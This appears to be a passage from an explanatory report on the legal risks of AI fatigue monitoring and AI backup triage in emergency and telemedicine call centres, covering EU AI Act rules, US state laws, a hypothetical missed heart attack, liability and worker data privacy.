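Monitoring for stress is legally much riskier than monitoring for fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the Commission reads the safety exception narrowly and doesn't extend it to general monitoring for stress or burnout. A voice tool may therefore be legal if it reports that a call-taker has probably been awake for 18 hours, but illegal if it reports that the call-taker is distressed, even though both reports could come from nearly the same recordings. The Forum also points out that signs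 of fatigue can look like emotions, so a service should check what a tool measures and not rely only on its supplier's label.

A legal fatigue detector may still be high-risk because of how the employer uses it. The law firm Faegre Drinker says this category includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or monitors performance at work. One high-risk example in the European Commission's *Employment* is a tutoring platform that automatically suspends a tutor's account for a month after three weeks of low scores. An AI system that takes cases away from a nurse because of recent mistakes looks similar, although the suspension might last only an hour.

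A rule that ends a shift after ten hours is unlikely to count as AI, so a service can avoid much of this law by using a fixed time limit instead of a fatigue detector.

The ban on emotion recognition at work already applies, but the high-risk requirements don't yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

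- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency calls and worker management.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product regulated by certain EU safety laws. This may include some telemedicine software that counts as a medical device.

Systems on the market before the relevant date have longer to comply, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The final deadline for systems used by public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public ambulance service that buys a dispatch system in 2027 could run it for more than two years before the requirements apply.

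### US state laws on AI in care

Several American states have restricted what AI can do in healthcare, which matters more for telemedicine than for dispatch. Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, so a remote therapy service there couldn't hand a tired therapist's session over to an AI.

Texas is more permissive. Its Senate Bill 1188, also from 2025, lets clinicians use AI to help with diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Another Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, but in an emergency they can do so as soon as reasonably possible. Oregon's House Bill 2748 bars AI, including a backup that replaces a nurse, from using the title "registered nurse".

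None of these laws is about sending ambulances, so a 911 centre would have to look to its state's emergency-call rules and its medical director's protocols.

### A missed heart attack

Suppose a nurse on an urgent-care line fails two fatigue tests at 4 a.m. Software suspends the nurse and gives the next call to an AI system. The caller is a 58-year-old man with jaw pain who mentions that he is sweating. The AI tells him to see a dentist in the morning, and two hours later he dies of a heart attack. A supervisor was supposed to check the AI's decisions but was answering calls.

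The nurse probably has the least to answer for, because the nurse had no authority over that call. That could change if the nurse had already spoken to the man and didn't mention his sweating in the handoff. A professional regulator might also ask why the nurse came to work so tired.

The supervisor's position is harder. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter whether the overseer followed the instructions for using it. Those instructions might require the supervisor to check every decision to send no help. But if the service also gave the supervisor a full load of calls, it created the situation Gaube and colleagues warn about, in which someone is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

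The family would most likely sue the service. In England, the Court of Appeal decided in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000) that an ambulance service can owe a patient a duty of care once it accepts a 999 call. The family would have to show that the service fell below a reasonable standard and that proper advice would probably have saved the man.

It isn't clear what a reasonable standard means for an AI backup. Suppose the tired nurse would get 60 decisions in 1,000 wrong and the AI gets 50 wrong. Switching prevents ten mistakes, but nobody can identify the ten patients who were spared, while the families of the 50 patients the AI got wrong know what happened to them. The service would argue that it chose the safer of its two options. The families would reply that patients are entitled to a competent nurse, and that tiredness has never been much of an excuse for mistakes. They could add that the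 service should have had a rested nurse on call.

Keeping the nurse on duty would also have carried legal risk. If the nurse had then missed the heart attack, the two failed tests would have been evidence that the service knew about the danger. This gives services a reason not to measure fatigue. Legislators could weaken that incentive by shielding services from liability if they follow an approved fatigue procedure, though a weak procedure would protect bad services as well.

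The supplier might also be liable if the software was defective. A new EU Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The family would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. Missing one heart attack doesn't prove a defect, since every triage system misses some. English law is less clear about whether software on its own counts as a product. If its contract required a clinician to review every decision, the supplier would also point to that.

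In the US, the result could depend on the state. Many states protect 911 centres and their staff from claims of ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence. Whether that protection extends to a private company's AI depends on each law's wording. No reported judgment seems to have dealt with a case like this one.

Whatever the law says, the first dispute would be over who was in charge at the time, so the handoff record should also show who could override the AI. Before using the system, the service should name in writing the person who oversees it on each shift.

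### Who gets to see the fatigue records

Fatigue records can reveal more than whether someone is fit to take calls. A year of bad scores might suggest a sleep disorder, a new baby, a second job or heavy drinking. Mou and colleagues mention that a system like theirs could use biomarkers to describe the person's condition. That would make a record of right and wrong answers much more like a medical file. The GDPR gives health data extra protection.

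Asking workers for consent doesn't solve the problem, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The European Commission's *Recital 44* gives this imbalance of power as a reason for banning emotion recognition at work. Hungary's data protection authority took a similar view in 2022, when it ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that the AI Act focuses too much on product safety to correct the imbalance, and calls for more rules for particular sectors.

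Using fatigue scores could also discriminate against older call-takers. Reaction times tend to slow with age, so a fixed threshold might suspend them more often even if they triage just as well as their younger colleagues. Comparing people with their own rested scores would reduce this problem, but the service would have to keep more data about each of them.

The usual safeguards are to collect as little data as possible and use it only for its original purpose. A supervisor needs to know that a call-taker failed two tests, but not the call-taker's heart rate or hours of sleep. Under the Commission's guidelines, data collected under the safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition can't serve any other purpose, and a service could apply the same rule to fatigue data. It would then have to keep the scores out of promotion and disciplinary decisions. Employers in the EU will also have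 to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work.

Deleting records quickly protects privacy, but it can destroy the evidence an operator needs for an appeal or a family needs for a lawsuit. In England, families usually have three years to bring a claim over a death. The service could keep the log of who had authority for as long as it keeps the call recording, and delete the raw video, voice measurements and test scores after the deadline for appeals. If a patient was harmed or the operator objected, it would keep all of these records from that shift until the case was over.
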